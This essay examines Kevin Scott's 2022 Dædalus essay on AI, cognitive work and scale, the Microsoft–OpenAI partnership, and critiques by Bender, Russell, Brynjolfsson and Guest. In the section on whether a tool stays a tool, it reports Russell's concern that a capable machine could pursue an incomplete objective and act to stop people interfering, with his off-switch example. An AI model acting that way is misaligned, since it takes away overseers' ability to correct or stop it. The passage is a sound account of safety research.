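# Kevin Scott's 2022 essay on AI, cognitive work and scale

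## The essay and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership behind it

Kevin Scott's *I Do Not Think It Means What You Think It Means* is an essay about artificial intelligence (AI) and the kinds of work it can help people do. Subtitled *Artificial Intelligence, Cognitive Work & Scale*, it appeared in the spring 2022 issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (volume 151, number 2, pages 75–84). It came out months before OpenAI, whose models supply Scott's main examples, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Until then, large AI models had mostly interested specialists.

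Scott is Microsoft's chief technology officer. According to his author note, he was also executive vice president of technology and research, had written the book *Reprogramming the American Dream* (2020), and hosted the podcast *Behind the Tech*. In the essay, he says he began programming in the 1980s and spent a decade or more building an older kind of machine learning system, which learned from examples that people had labelled by hand.

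Scott argues that AI systems are tools that people make to help other people with cognitive work, meaning effort that results in a solved problem. In his view, models trained on more data with more computing power make better tools because they do a given task better and can do a wider range of tasks. He concludes that the most general models can serve as building blocks for other people's software, and that improving them further will take larger models and even more computing power.

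Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that Scott was also one of the two people who drove the company's decision to invest in OpenAI. The essay is partly a public statement of the reasoning behind that investment, and court cases have since made much of the private reasoning public.

### Terms

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running examples through the network repeatedly while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The total calculation this takes is called the training compute. Most of it runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video games that also suit this kind of arithmetic.

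A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Older systems needed examples labeled by people, such as many thousands of emails marked as spam or harmless. Pretraining, the first and most general stage in building a language model, does not need these labels. The algorithm hides a word in an ordinary text, the network guesses it, and the algorithm checks the guess against the original. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further for a particular kind of task. OpenAI made Codex, the model behind the programming assistant Copilot, by fine-tuning its 2020 large language model, GPT-3, on computer code.

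Scott does not use the term "agent", which has since become common. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, for instance by writing a program, running it, reading the error messages and trying again. Copilot in 2022, by contrast, produced each piece of code only when a person asked for it.

### How Scott came to bet on scale

Most of what outsiders know about Scott's change of mind comes from exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, which he co-founded. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the documents before the trial. Musk's side selected the latest batch to support its own claims, so the record is partial.

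OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and Amazon's cloud business was among its donors. Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a customer for Azure, its own cloud service. In August 2016 Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft over three years, and the two organisations announced a partnership that November. A year later OpenAI asked for far more computing, 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs, to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost ruled out the deal, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

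By January 2018 Microsoft's executives were arguing over whether OpenAI was worth keeping. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) described their scepticism after the email thread came out at the trial. Scott objected on commercial grounds, writing that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (interchangeable chips), which held no interest for the company. Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, doubted OpenAI's research itself. He had visited a year earlier and had not seen "any immediate breakthrough in AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental tasks). Scott acknowledged that OpenAI was quickly gaining credibility among AI researchers. He worried that it might leave for Amazon and disparage Azure, but he was not sure that its goodwill was worth the price.

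Seventeen months later he had changed his mind. On 12 June 2019 he emailed Nadella and Bill Gates; a partly redacted copy survives as Nadella and Scott (2019), *Thoughts on OpenAI*. He admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed over game-playing "stunts", and called this a mistake. He was alarmed that these laboratories had used the infrastructure they built for games to work on language, and that Microsoft could not easily copy the results.

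His example was BERT, a Google language model whose large version had 340 million parameters. Google had shared the design, but Microsoft still took about six months to train a copy because its infrastructure was not up to the job. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so Scott reckoned it had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. He could see the effect in Google's products. A measure Microsoft tracked of how well Google Search answered questions had just jumped by 10 percentage points, and Gmail's auto-complete was getting "scarily good". He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

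In the legible parts of the email, Scott argues from a competitor's products and a failure in his own engineering organisation, not from a general law that larger models get better. This case is narrower and more practical than the one he published three years later. Nadella forwarded the email the same day to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted to do the deal.

Gates was less convinced and, according to Nadella, wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Scott and Hood still asked the board that month to approve a $1 billion investment. GeekWire reported, when Scott testified in 2026, that he had warned in their memo that Microsoft's "gaps in experience and talent" would make a programme of its own slow and risky. He also wanted Azure to run what he called a frontier AI workload, for a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure it had to build.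 Google already had such a customer in its own researchers.

The board agreed, and the companies announced the deal in July 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option on a second billion, and received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. By then OpenAI had a for-profit company under its nonprofit, with a cap on what investors could earn. Microsoft supplied 85% of the capital from outside investors (the limited partners), which gave it an effective veto over changes to the company's structure.

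Within six months the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer together, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to the model. Scott had earlier objected to OpenAI's treating Microsoft as a supply of chips. Microsoft was now supplying a great many of them, but in return it received a share of what they produced.

### What was not public in 2022

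Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in OpenAI and its GPT-3 licence were public by spring 2022, but Scott's emails and the board memo were still private. The 2019 email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Confino (2024) reported on it that May in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, two years after the essay.

In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to a second investment in OpenAI, of up to $2 billion, which neither company disclosed until January 2023. During the negotiations, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

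By 2022 Microsoft was pressing OpenAI for revenue. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes at the time that the goal people inside the company cited most was $100 million of revenue that year. According to her deposition, Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach this figure to justify the next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. The account is secondhand, since Murati was relaying Altman's description of what Nadella and Scott had said. If it is accurate, Scott was helping to set a sales target for OpenAI in the same year that he presented its models to readers of a scholarly journal.

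Nadella worried about how far the commitment had gone. In April 2022 he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to the early personal computer business, in which Microsoft supplied IBM's software and then outgrew it. In 2026 he testified in court that the investment had been a "one-way door", GeekWire reported. Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams.

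### Scott's commercial interest

Readers of *Dædalus* could learn from the author note where Scott worked, and he writes openly in the essay of "our AI supercomputers" and of his colleagues at Microsoft Research. He describes GPT-3 and Codex as perhaps the most impressive recent results from large models. He presents Copilot as a product that OpenAI developed with GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, and he quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. He does not state that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI or held an exclusive licence to GPT-3. A historian reading the essay might well not have known both facts, though a software engineer probably would have. Scott may not have been free to mention the 2021 investment, however, because the companies were keeping it confidential.

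Scott's interest in the partnership's success does not refute his argument. Whether larger models do more useful work doesn't depend on who wrote the essay, and much of his evidence is published research that others can check. His interest is a reason to check his claims, especially the steps that rest on his own judgement.

Scott cites an OpenAI estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000 between 2012 and 2018. He argues that because compute is expensive, such investments make sense only insofar as scale makes neural networks better at cognitive work. He also offers other evidence, which he needs because companies do overspend. By 2022 he had himself asked a board for a billion dollars to spend this way, which makes him a poor judge of whether such spending is evidence for his claim.

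Scott also forecast that general models would need to grow and use more training compute to improve. His employer, Microsoft, rents out compute, so it stood to gain directly from that demand regardless of whose models turned out best. Hood had pointed out in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return on its shares.

The other half of the thesis, that AI assists people, is also convenient for a company that sells an assistant. But there is some reason to think that people at Microsoft held this view before they had much to sell. In the January 2018 thread, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientist, said he had proposed working with OpenAI on "extending human intellect with AI" rather than beating humans at games, but had not sensed much interest.

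The 2019 email also counts in Scott's favour. He argued for the importance of scale in private, against his own earlier opinion, before Microsoft had any shares in OpenAI to protect. His belief seems to have led to the investment rather than the reverse. This is good evidence that he was sincere but rather weak evidence that he was right, since he was generalising from about a year of watching Google. Once Microsoft had gone through Nadella's one-way door, Scott would have found it much harder to change his mind a second time.

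### The partnership since 2022

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. That month the company's president, Brad Smith, projected in a memo to its board a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella later testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. Scott remained close to the partnership. While Altman was negotiating his return after OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, Scott and Nadella texted their opinions on who should join the new board, although Microsoft had no seat on it.

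The two companies rewrote their contract in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would hold roughly 27% of its restructured for-profit company, a stake worth about $135 billion, and that OpenAI would buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032. Some of its rights would remain exclusive until OpenAI reached AGI, which an independent expert panel would have to verify.

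That exclusivity lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft announced that its licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. These payments no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress, so a declaration of AGI would not end them.

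Musk's lawsuit came to trial in the same weeks. He had sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI had broken a commitment to keep the laboratory a nonprofit and that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach. His lawyers emphasized an email that Scott sent on 7 March 2018, after learning that OpenAI planned a commercial arm. In it, Scott wondered whether the big donors knew of the plan and wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open research effort so that it could "go build a closed, for-profit thing on its back".

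Scott testified on 13 May 2026 that he had been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue the plans it was pitching, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board. Later in 2018 he had learned over dinner with Altman that Hoffman was investing in the new for-profit company, which settled that worry. Scott had also said that when he wrote the email he had no understanding of whether OpenAI released its technology openly. In a short cross-examination, Musk's lawyer produced an earlier message in which Horvitz told Scott that OpenAI had been sharing its work, and Scott confirmed receiving it.

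On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued after the three-year limit had passed (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the trial mainly adds documents and sworn testimony to the history of Scott's bet.

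Microsoft's share of OpenAI has since slipped a little. In its annual report for the year to 30 June 2026, Microsoft put the stake at approximately 25% and said it had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. It recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI that year. This revenue then started coming in faster. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found in the next quarterly filing that Microsoft had received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI between July and September, about 11% of its total revenue and more than it made from Xbox.

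Hood's 2019 forecast has held up well. This revenue is weaker support for Scott's claim about usefulness, because OpenAI can pay for computing with its investors' money as well as its customers'. But it is a very good measure of how much Microsoft now has at stake in the claim. Ten billion dollars a quarter is about $109 million a day, more than the revenue OpenAI was struggling to reach in all of 2022.

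## Scott's argument and the views opposed to it

Scott begins his essay by discussing theories of work, though Microsoft's deal with OpenAI did not depend on one. He complains that nobody has such a theory for the kind of work most of his readers do.

### Work without a measure

In everyday speech, "work" means applying effort to achieve some effect, and people rarely misunderstand the word. Industrial machines required a stricter definition. Nineteenth-century scientists, including Sadi Carnot, James Joule and Lord Kelvin, defined work as weight lifted through a height and built thermodynamics, the science of heat and energy, around that idea. Lifting 10 kilograms by 2 metres takes about 196 joules of work whether a horse or a steam engine does it, so an engineer can compare the two. Engineers can also use thermodynamics to calculate the most work any engine could get from a given amount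 of heat.

Scott's job at Microsoft involves very little physical work. He meets people, listens, codes and writes to solve problems, such as how to run simulations of molecules faster or how to work around a firmware fault that threatens the supply of compute. He calls this cognitive work and notes that it has no precise definition or unit of measurement. Wikipedia defines a knowledge worker only as someone whose main capital is knowledge, then lists professions. Scott argues that without a better account of cognitive work, it is hard to predict how machines will affect it or to plan for those effects.

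Scott does not want engineers to wait for the theory. He argues that people built industrial machines before they fully understood them because it was "blindingly obvious why they were useful". The history supports him, since steam engines were pumping out mines long before Carnot's theory of heat engines. But his position also means that the practical half of the essay cannot depend on the theoretical half.

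### Solomonoff induction

Scott's candidate for a theory comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the ten people at the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. Solomonoff wanted a general method for predicting from data, so he combined Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simplest explanation that fits, with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

Solomonoff's method treats each explanation as a program, a string of zeros and ones (bits), for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. It keeps every program p that reproduces the data so far and gives it the weight

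w(p) = 2^(−length of p in bits)

Each extra bit therefore halves a program's weight. To find the probability of each possible next observation, you add up the weights of the programs that predict it and divide by the total weight.

Suppose that only two programs reproduce the data, one 10 bits long and the other 20. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576, a ratio of 1,024 to 1, so the shorter program has about 99.9% of the total weight. If it predicts that the next digit will be 1 and the longer program predicts 0, the method gives a 1 a probability of about 99.9%. If the digit is 0, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight. Someone who had kept only the simplest explanation would now have none. The full method uses infinitely many programs, and enough long ones can together outweigh a short one. In this example, 1,024 programs of 20 bits would equal the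 weight of the 10-bit program.

Nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it requires knowing which programs reproduce the data. Some programs run forever, and it follows from Alan Turing's work in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. Suppose a 9-bit program has been running for a year without result. It should get twice the weight of a 10-bit program that produces the data if it eventually produces the data too, and no weight if it never does. Waiting longer improves the estimate, but in general you can't tell how far off it still is. Solomonoff proved that the method is uncomputable, and Scott is clear that training a neural network differs from it. He values Solomonoff induction as an ideal because it covers every explanation that a computer could express.

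He also calls program length a precise measure of simplicity. It is precise only after someone has chosen a universal machine, because a program that takes 10 bits on one may take thousands on another. The difference in shortest program length between any two machines has a fixed limit, so it hardly matters for an enormous body of data, but it could reverse the simplicity ranking for a small one.

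### Compression and generalization

Scott explains the appeal of the method with a remark by OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever that "compression equals generalization." For example, a program could reproduce a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 by storing them all or by printing "01" over and over, but only the second, shorter program predicts the next digit. A program can be much shorter than its data only by using some regularity in the data, and regularities often carry over to new cases.

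This idea applies directly to language models, though he does not explain how. If a model gives the next word a probability of 1 in 8, a computer can encode that word in 3 bits; at 1 in 2, it needs only 1 bit. So a model that gets better at predicting text can compress it further. "Equals" is still too strong, because a pattern can hold throughout the training text and fail outside it.

Scott then applies the idea to people. Human brains have not changed much since antiquity, but mathematics and the scientific method have let people go from designing aqueducts to designing microprocessors. He thinks of such tools as a compression algorithm that gets "more mileage" out of a brain, and on this view AI is the next in a long line of them. His current programs are shorter than the ones he wrote when he was young and do far more, which he credits mostly to better programming tools rather than to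 his own improvement.

This is the least supported part of the argument. Scott asks how any of this helps us understand cognitive work, and answers with an analogy in which refining and combining our tools "may very well be the human version" of compression. But Solomonoff induction is a theory of prediction. It doesn't cover which problems are worth solving, or account for how long a program takes to run. In mathematics, Scott's own example, a short program could list every theorem that follows from a set of axioms, given unlimited time, so by Solomonoff's measure those theorems add almost nothing to the axioms. Yet finding a proof of the one theorem you care about may still take a whole career. If cognitive work is effort that results in a solved problem, program length doesn't measure most of that effort.

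### Models as building blocks

The practical argument is stronger. Engineers increasingly build AI systems from neural networks, much as they build forklifts from motors, pistons and bearings. Scott describes two ways that more training compute has improved these networks.

The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, are short to write down but can take an enormous amount of computation to solve for something as complicated as the weather. Zongyi Li and colleagues at Caltech trained a neural network to approximate the solutions, and in some circumstances it was up to a thousand times faster than the best existing solvers. By comparison, Scott was often happy with a 5% improvement in his own graduate research. Scientists can train such neural solvers on the output of an accurate but slow simulation. The example is impressive, but it fits his theory poorly because the network's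 parameters take up far more room than the equations, and the network saves time, which Solomonoff's measure does not include.

His other example is transfer learning, which applies what a model learned from one set of data to other tasks. A model pretrained on a vast amount of unlabelled text can serve many purposes. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI used BERT in a system called Aristo, which scored above 90% on the multiple-choice part of New York's eighth-grade science exam. A Microsoft model, DeBERTa, was the first to beat the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a set of tests of language comprehension. GPT-3 could write code that did not appear in its training data, a surprise that led OpenAI to build Codex.

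When one model is useful for many tasks, its maker can train it once and let other developers build on it. Scott calls this a platform model, and researchers at Stanford call it a foundation model. Increasing the scale of such a model improves its results on each task and widens the range of tasks it can do. Scott expects transfer learning to speed up AI over the next few years, perhaps more than anything else will, and he bases his forecast that models will have to grow on recent trends in transfer learning.

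The strongest version of Scott's argument is that people have always got more out of limited brains by making reusable tools, that a large pretrained model is an unusually reusable tool, and that such models have so far become more useful as they grew. This argument doesn't depend on Solomonoff's work, but it does depend on the trend continuing. Scott supports that assumption with a few years of results and doesn't explain why it should hold.

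### Doubts about what scale buys

Scott asks whether these models recall answers from "superhumanly big memories" or have compressed what they saw in a way that lets them solve new problems. He acknowledges a debate about what, if anything, language models learn, and cites a paper by four researchers for the sceptical side. Without pursuing the debate further, he says that large amounts of data and compute do seem to capture useful things that no human had encountered before.

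In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) start from the view that language pairs form (the words) with meaning. A language model's training data contains only form, so the model can learn only which forms tend to go together. They describe the model as stitching together sequences of words by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) People find meaning in the result because they read by imagining what the writer knew and intended, even when there is no writer, so fluent text is poor evidence of understanding.

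Bender and colleagues accept that larger models get higher scores, but they question what the scores show. They note that Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-3, have kept benefiting from more parameters and more data. Other researchers removed accidental clues from the questions in comprehension tests and found that some models had relied on those clues to do well. Aristo's exam results and DeBERTa's SuperGLUE score are the kind of evidence Bender and colleagues distrust.

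Scott takes the 300,000-fold growth in training compute as a sign that scale works, while Bender and colleagues use the same estimate to show its drawbacks. They cite a calculation that training one Transformer, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They argue that the people climate change hits first are among the least likely to benefit from large English-language models. They also want developers to collect only as much training data as they can document, because models trained on text gathered indiscriminately from the internet pick up the prejudices in it.

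Scott could accept much of this. He claims that the models are useful, and a pocket calculator is useful without understanding arithmetic. The criticism threatens his case mainly on problems unlike anything in the training data, where a system that only recombined familiar sequences should fail. Researchers can test this. The claim about meaning is harder to test, because someone who holds it can accept almost any score and still deny that the model understood. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still holds that the models behind ChatGPT and Claude are "only manipulating linguistic form", but even if that is right, we can't infer from it how useful the next model will be.

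Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, raised a different doubt about scale in the same issue of *Dædalus*. In *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), he thought it "overly optimistic" to suppose that general-purpose AI, meaning systems that could quickly learn to perform well at any task people can do, needed only more data or computing power. Language systems already processed thousands of times more text than any human had read, but their grasp of language was still brittle. He thought the field would probably move back over the next decade towards modular systems built on logic and probability, with neural networks connecting them to raw images and sound. He admitted that many colleagues disagreed.

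### Whether a tool stays a tool

Early in the essay, Scott asks whether AI will be another instrument, like the machines of the industrial revolution, or will "become something else", but he never answers. In an endnote he says he is avoiding the word "intelligence" because it is burdened with "imprecision and poor analogy". He mentions safety only once, in his list of problems at work, where he asks how to make sure the next model "does not produce adverse effects", but he doesn't say what those effects might be.

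Scott's decision to avoid the word "intelligence" is defensible. Bender, who disagrees with him on most points, also calls the concept ill-defined. But avoiding the word lets Scott bypass the definition that worries Russell. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, a machine is intelligent if it chooses actions likely to achieve the objective people give it. This works for Go, where the rules define winning. In the wider world, people cannot write down everything they care about, and a very capable machine might pursue an incomplete objective at their expense and act in advance to stop them from interfering. It would not need consciousness or goals of its own to do this.

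Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. He models this mathematically as an assistance game. In the simplest version, a robot must maximise a person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The robot starts with a range of guesses and updates them based on what the person does, asks for or leaves alone.

Such a robot might let someone switch it off because it is unsure whether its plan would help them. Suppose it thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person. If it goes ahead, its expected result is 0. If it lets the person decide, and the person stops only the bad plan, it gets +10 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of +5. A robot that was certain its plan was worth +10 would gain nothing by letting the person decide. The result depends on the person judging correctly, and Russell lists human irrationality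 among the unsolved problems. For example, a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude that someone who lost at chess had wanted to lose.

Scott treats helping people as part of what an AI system is, whereas Russell sees it as a property that engineers have to design in, and that almost all current systems were built without. Scott's description was more defensible in 2022, when Copilot wrote a piece of code on request and then stopped. It fits less well when an agent chooses its own intermediate steps, because the person no longer directs each action.

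### Assisting workers and replacing them

A tool can put its user out of a job even if it is perfectly obedient. In *The Turing Trap*, published in the same issue, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) distinguishes augmentation, in which technology enables people to do things they could not do before, from automation, in which it does what they already did. He accepts that both can raise productivity but argues that they differ in who gains. Workers whom technology augments remain indispensable and can bargain for a share of the gains. Workers whom it can replace lose that power, and their incomes come to depend on the people who control the machines. The "Turing trap" is an economy stuck in this condition, where those without power cannot improve their position.

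Brynjolfsson is at least as enthusiastic about augmentation as Scott. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free pottery, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, so he thinks merely copying what workers do is too modest a goal.

Brynjolfsson nevertheless expects too much automation, because three groups have reasons to prefer it. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing task than to redesign the business, and labour is the largest cost in almost every company's budget. Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021, the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. He proposes changing these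 incentives instead of slowing the technology. He also thinks most technologies both augment and automate, depending on how people deploy them. If he is right, calling AI a tool gives little indication of whether it will augment workers or replace them.

Brynjolfsson's argument also bears on platform models. Knowledge in a worker's head belongs to that worker, and an employer has to pay for it. Once it is in digital form, he argues, someone else can own it, transfer it and concentrate it. Scott looks forward to models that compress what people know into building blocks for everyone's software, but he does not discuss who will own them, although his employer was an obvious candidate.

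*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) starts from a position surprisingly close to Scott's. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, defines AI as a relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to perform some human cognitive labour. An abacus can qualify, and so can an alarm clock, which took over from the people who once went round waking dock workers. Guest then distinguishes three effects the relationship can have on the person. Enhancement is beneficial and builds skill, as the abacus does for mental arithmetic. Replacement is neutral, as when an adult who can already add uses a calculator. Displacement is harmful because it removes skill or prevents people from gaining it, as when a child uses the calculator before learning to add.

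Guest classes all use of language models for essay writing, image generators for art and chatbots for company as displacement. This seems too sweeping, because the calculator example shows that the same device can affect users differently. An experienced programmer using Copilot and a beginner who never learns to code might therefore belong in different categories. Guest would probably reply that a calculator does a precisely specified job whose result anyone can check, while a chatbot's output is hard to verify and its workings are opaque. That is a good reason for caution, but it applies less to code that a programmer can run and test.

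Guest and Bender also object that the word "AI" hides the people who do the work. Scott presents pretraining as learning "without direct human supervision", which is true in the sense that people don't label the text. But people wrote the text, usually without being paid for its use in training, and low-paid workers often rate a model's answers so that developers can improve it. On this view, other people did some of the cognitive work that a model seems to perform, earlier and out of the user's sight. This complicates the picture of "humans" helping "other humans", though it doesn't make the model less useful to the user.

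These views differ on two points that evidence can help settle. Scott expects larger models to keep becoming more useful, but Bender and colleagues, like Russell, doubt that scale helps as much as its advocates think. Scott also expects AI to assist people with their work, while Brynjolfsson and Guest see strong pressures for AI to take over that work.

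## Does scale keep making models more useful?

The spending that Scott offers as evidence for scale grew very fast. By the OpenAI estimate he cites, the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. That is about 18 doublings, or one every four months. Chips that double in power every two years would have improved eightfold over the same period. AI chips improved somewhat faster, but most of the increase had to come from buying many more of them and running them for longer.

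Scott infers that such spending makes sense only if scale works, but the spending is direct evidence only that laboratories expected scale to work. OpenAI's estimate goes from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing Go. The largest training run in the estimate produced a champion at a board game, the kind of project Scott himself had dismissed as a stunt.

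Scott gave a better argument in a July 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*. He said that OpenAI had an experimentally supported forecast of how its models would improve with scale, and that GPT-3 and GPT-4 then performed as expected. This success is evidence in a way that a budget isn't, because the forecast could have failed. However, Scott gave this account five years after the deal, and the legible parts of his 2019 email rely on Google's products instead. In the same interview, he warned that speculative spending on AI infrastructure would probably end as many earlier infrastructure booms had.

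### Neural solvers

Scott's first example of what the compute made possible is the Fourier Neural Operator, a neural solver by Zongyi Li and colleagues. It treats a pattern, such as the swirls in a fluid, as a sum of waves of different lengths. Each layer of the network splits the pattern into these waves, keeps only the longest, multiplies them by numbers learned in training and adds the results back together. A simpler calculation at each point restores some of the fine detail. The team trained the network on flows computed by a conventional solver. The trained network can jump from an early state of the fluid to a much later one, whereas the conventional solver must advance in many small time steps.

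On a grid of 256 by 256 points, the network took 0.005 seconds and the conventional solver took 2.2 seconds, 440 times as long. One test, working backwards from measurements of a flow to its starting state, required 30,000 runs. These took the network two and a half minutes and the solver more than 18 hours. But generating the training data and training the network had taken 12 hours, so the total time saved on this one problem was about a third, though the saving would grow with each further problem of the same kind.

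The comparison also depends on accuracy. The network's error ranged from under 1% on smooth flows to more than 15% on turbulent ones, and a conventional solver can run much faster too if you accept a rougher answer. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism*, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim (2024) examined how often researchers in this field make fair comparisons. For them, a fair comparison uses a good conventional method and matches the two methods on either accuracy or speed. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver on fluid problems, they judged that 60, or 79%, used a weak baseline.

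Weather forecasting has been a much harder test, because the existing models are excellent and forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a neural model into daily operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. It reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The US weather service followed in December 2025 with a model that needs 0.3% of the computing of its conventional one, though the first version was worse at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones. Scott's prediction that scientists would widely adopt this pattern looks correct, at least for weather.

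It is still poor evidence for scale. Li's team used a single graphics chip for 12 hours. The chip's full speed is about 16 trillion operations a second, so OpenAI used at least roughly 450,000 times as much compute to train GPT-3. GraphCast, an influential weather model from Google DeepMind, has about 37 million parameters, roughly a tenth as many as the BERT model that Microsoft struggled to copy in 2019. These small networks are useful because they learn from good simulations and records.

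### What GPT-3 could do

Scott's second example fits his claim much better. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier "nonsparse" language model, the ordinary kind that uses all its parameters on every word.

OpenAI's tests allow a fairly clean check, because the company trained eight versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and colleagues (2020) gave each version a few worked examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning it. The version with 13 billion parameters got about half of two-digit additions right. The full model got all of them right, along with 80% of three-digit additions, which the smaller one almost always got wrong. On SuperGLUE, a set of comprehension tests, the full model scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly above a large BERT model fine-tuned on thousands.

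These results support Scott's claim that larger models do the same task better, though the gains were uneven. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, while the best fine-tuned models scored 89 on SuperGLUE. Larger models could also do more kinds of tasks, as he claimed, but nobody could predict which ones.

Later models kept improving at the same task. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and professional subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, close to the practical ceiling of about 93%, since roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors. These later gains are weaker evidence about scale, because OpenAI changed much more than the size of its models, and because people had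 been discussing the test online since 2020, so some of the answers may have been in the training data.

### Recall or new solutions

Scott himself asks whether models recall answers or can solve "problems no one has ever solved before". To check for recall, Brown and colleagues had searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17. When the model was wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, which looks more like a calculation error than a memory error. But people already know how to add three-digit numbers, so solving these problems doesn't meet Scott's standard.

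On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), by optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts, describes it as one of the two big open problems in the field. The conjecture is about flat-sided shapes, such as the cube, and their counterparts in higher dimensions. An ant on a cube can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that in any such shape with n faces in d dimensions, the ant never needs more than n − d edges. For the cube, that is 6 − 3 = 3. The rule is of practical interest because the simplex method, a standard way to find the cheapest schedule or the most profitable production plan, moves along the edges of such a shape towards the best corner.

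Francisco Santos disproved the exact rule in 2010 with a shape in 43 dimensions that has 86 faces and two corners more than 43 edges apart. His shape did not rule out a weaker version, which allowed the ant more than n − d edges as long as the number never outgrew some fixed power of n, such as n² or n^10. Gil Kalai and Daniel Kleitman had proved an upper limit on this number in 1992, but their limit outgrows every fixed power, so the question remained open. The AI proof shows that no fixed power is enough, as Kalai announced in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). The proof was verified in Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

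The model cannot have recalled this answer, because nobody had found it before. Its training data very probably covered Santos's shape and other earlier constructions, and it may have combined ideas from them, but mathematicians do that too. The result rules out the view that models can only repeat solutions people have already found, though it doesn't bear on Bender's claim that they handle only linguistic form. One success doesn't show how often models fail at problems of this kind. It also doesn't show how much scale contributed, because OpenAI's training methods had changed a great deal since GPT-3.

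### Gains since 2024

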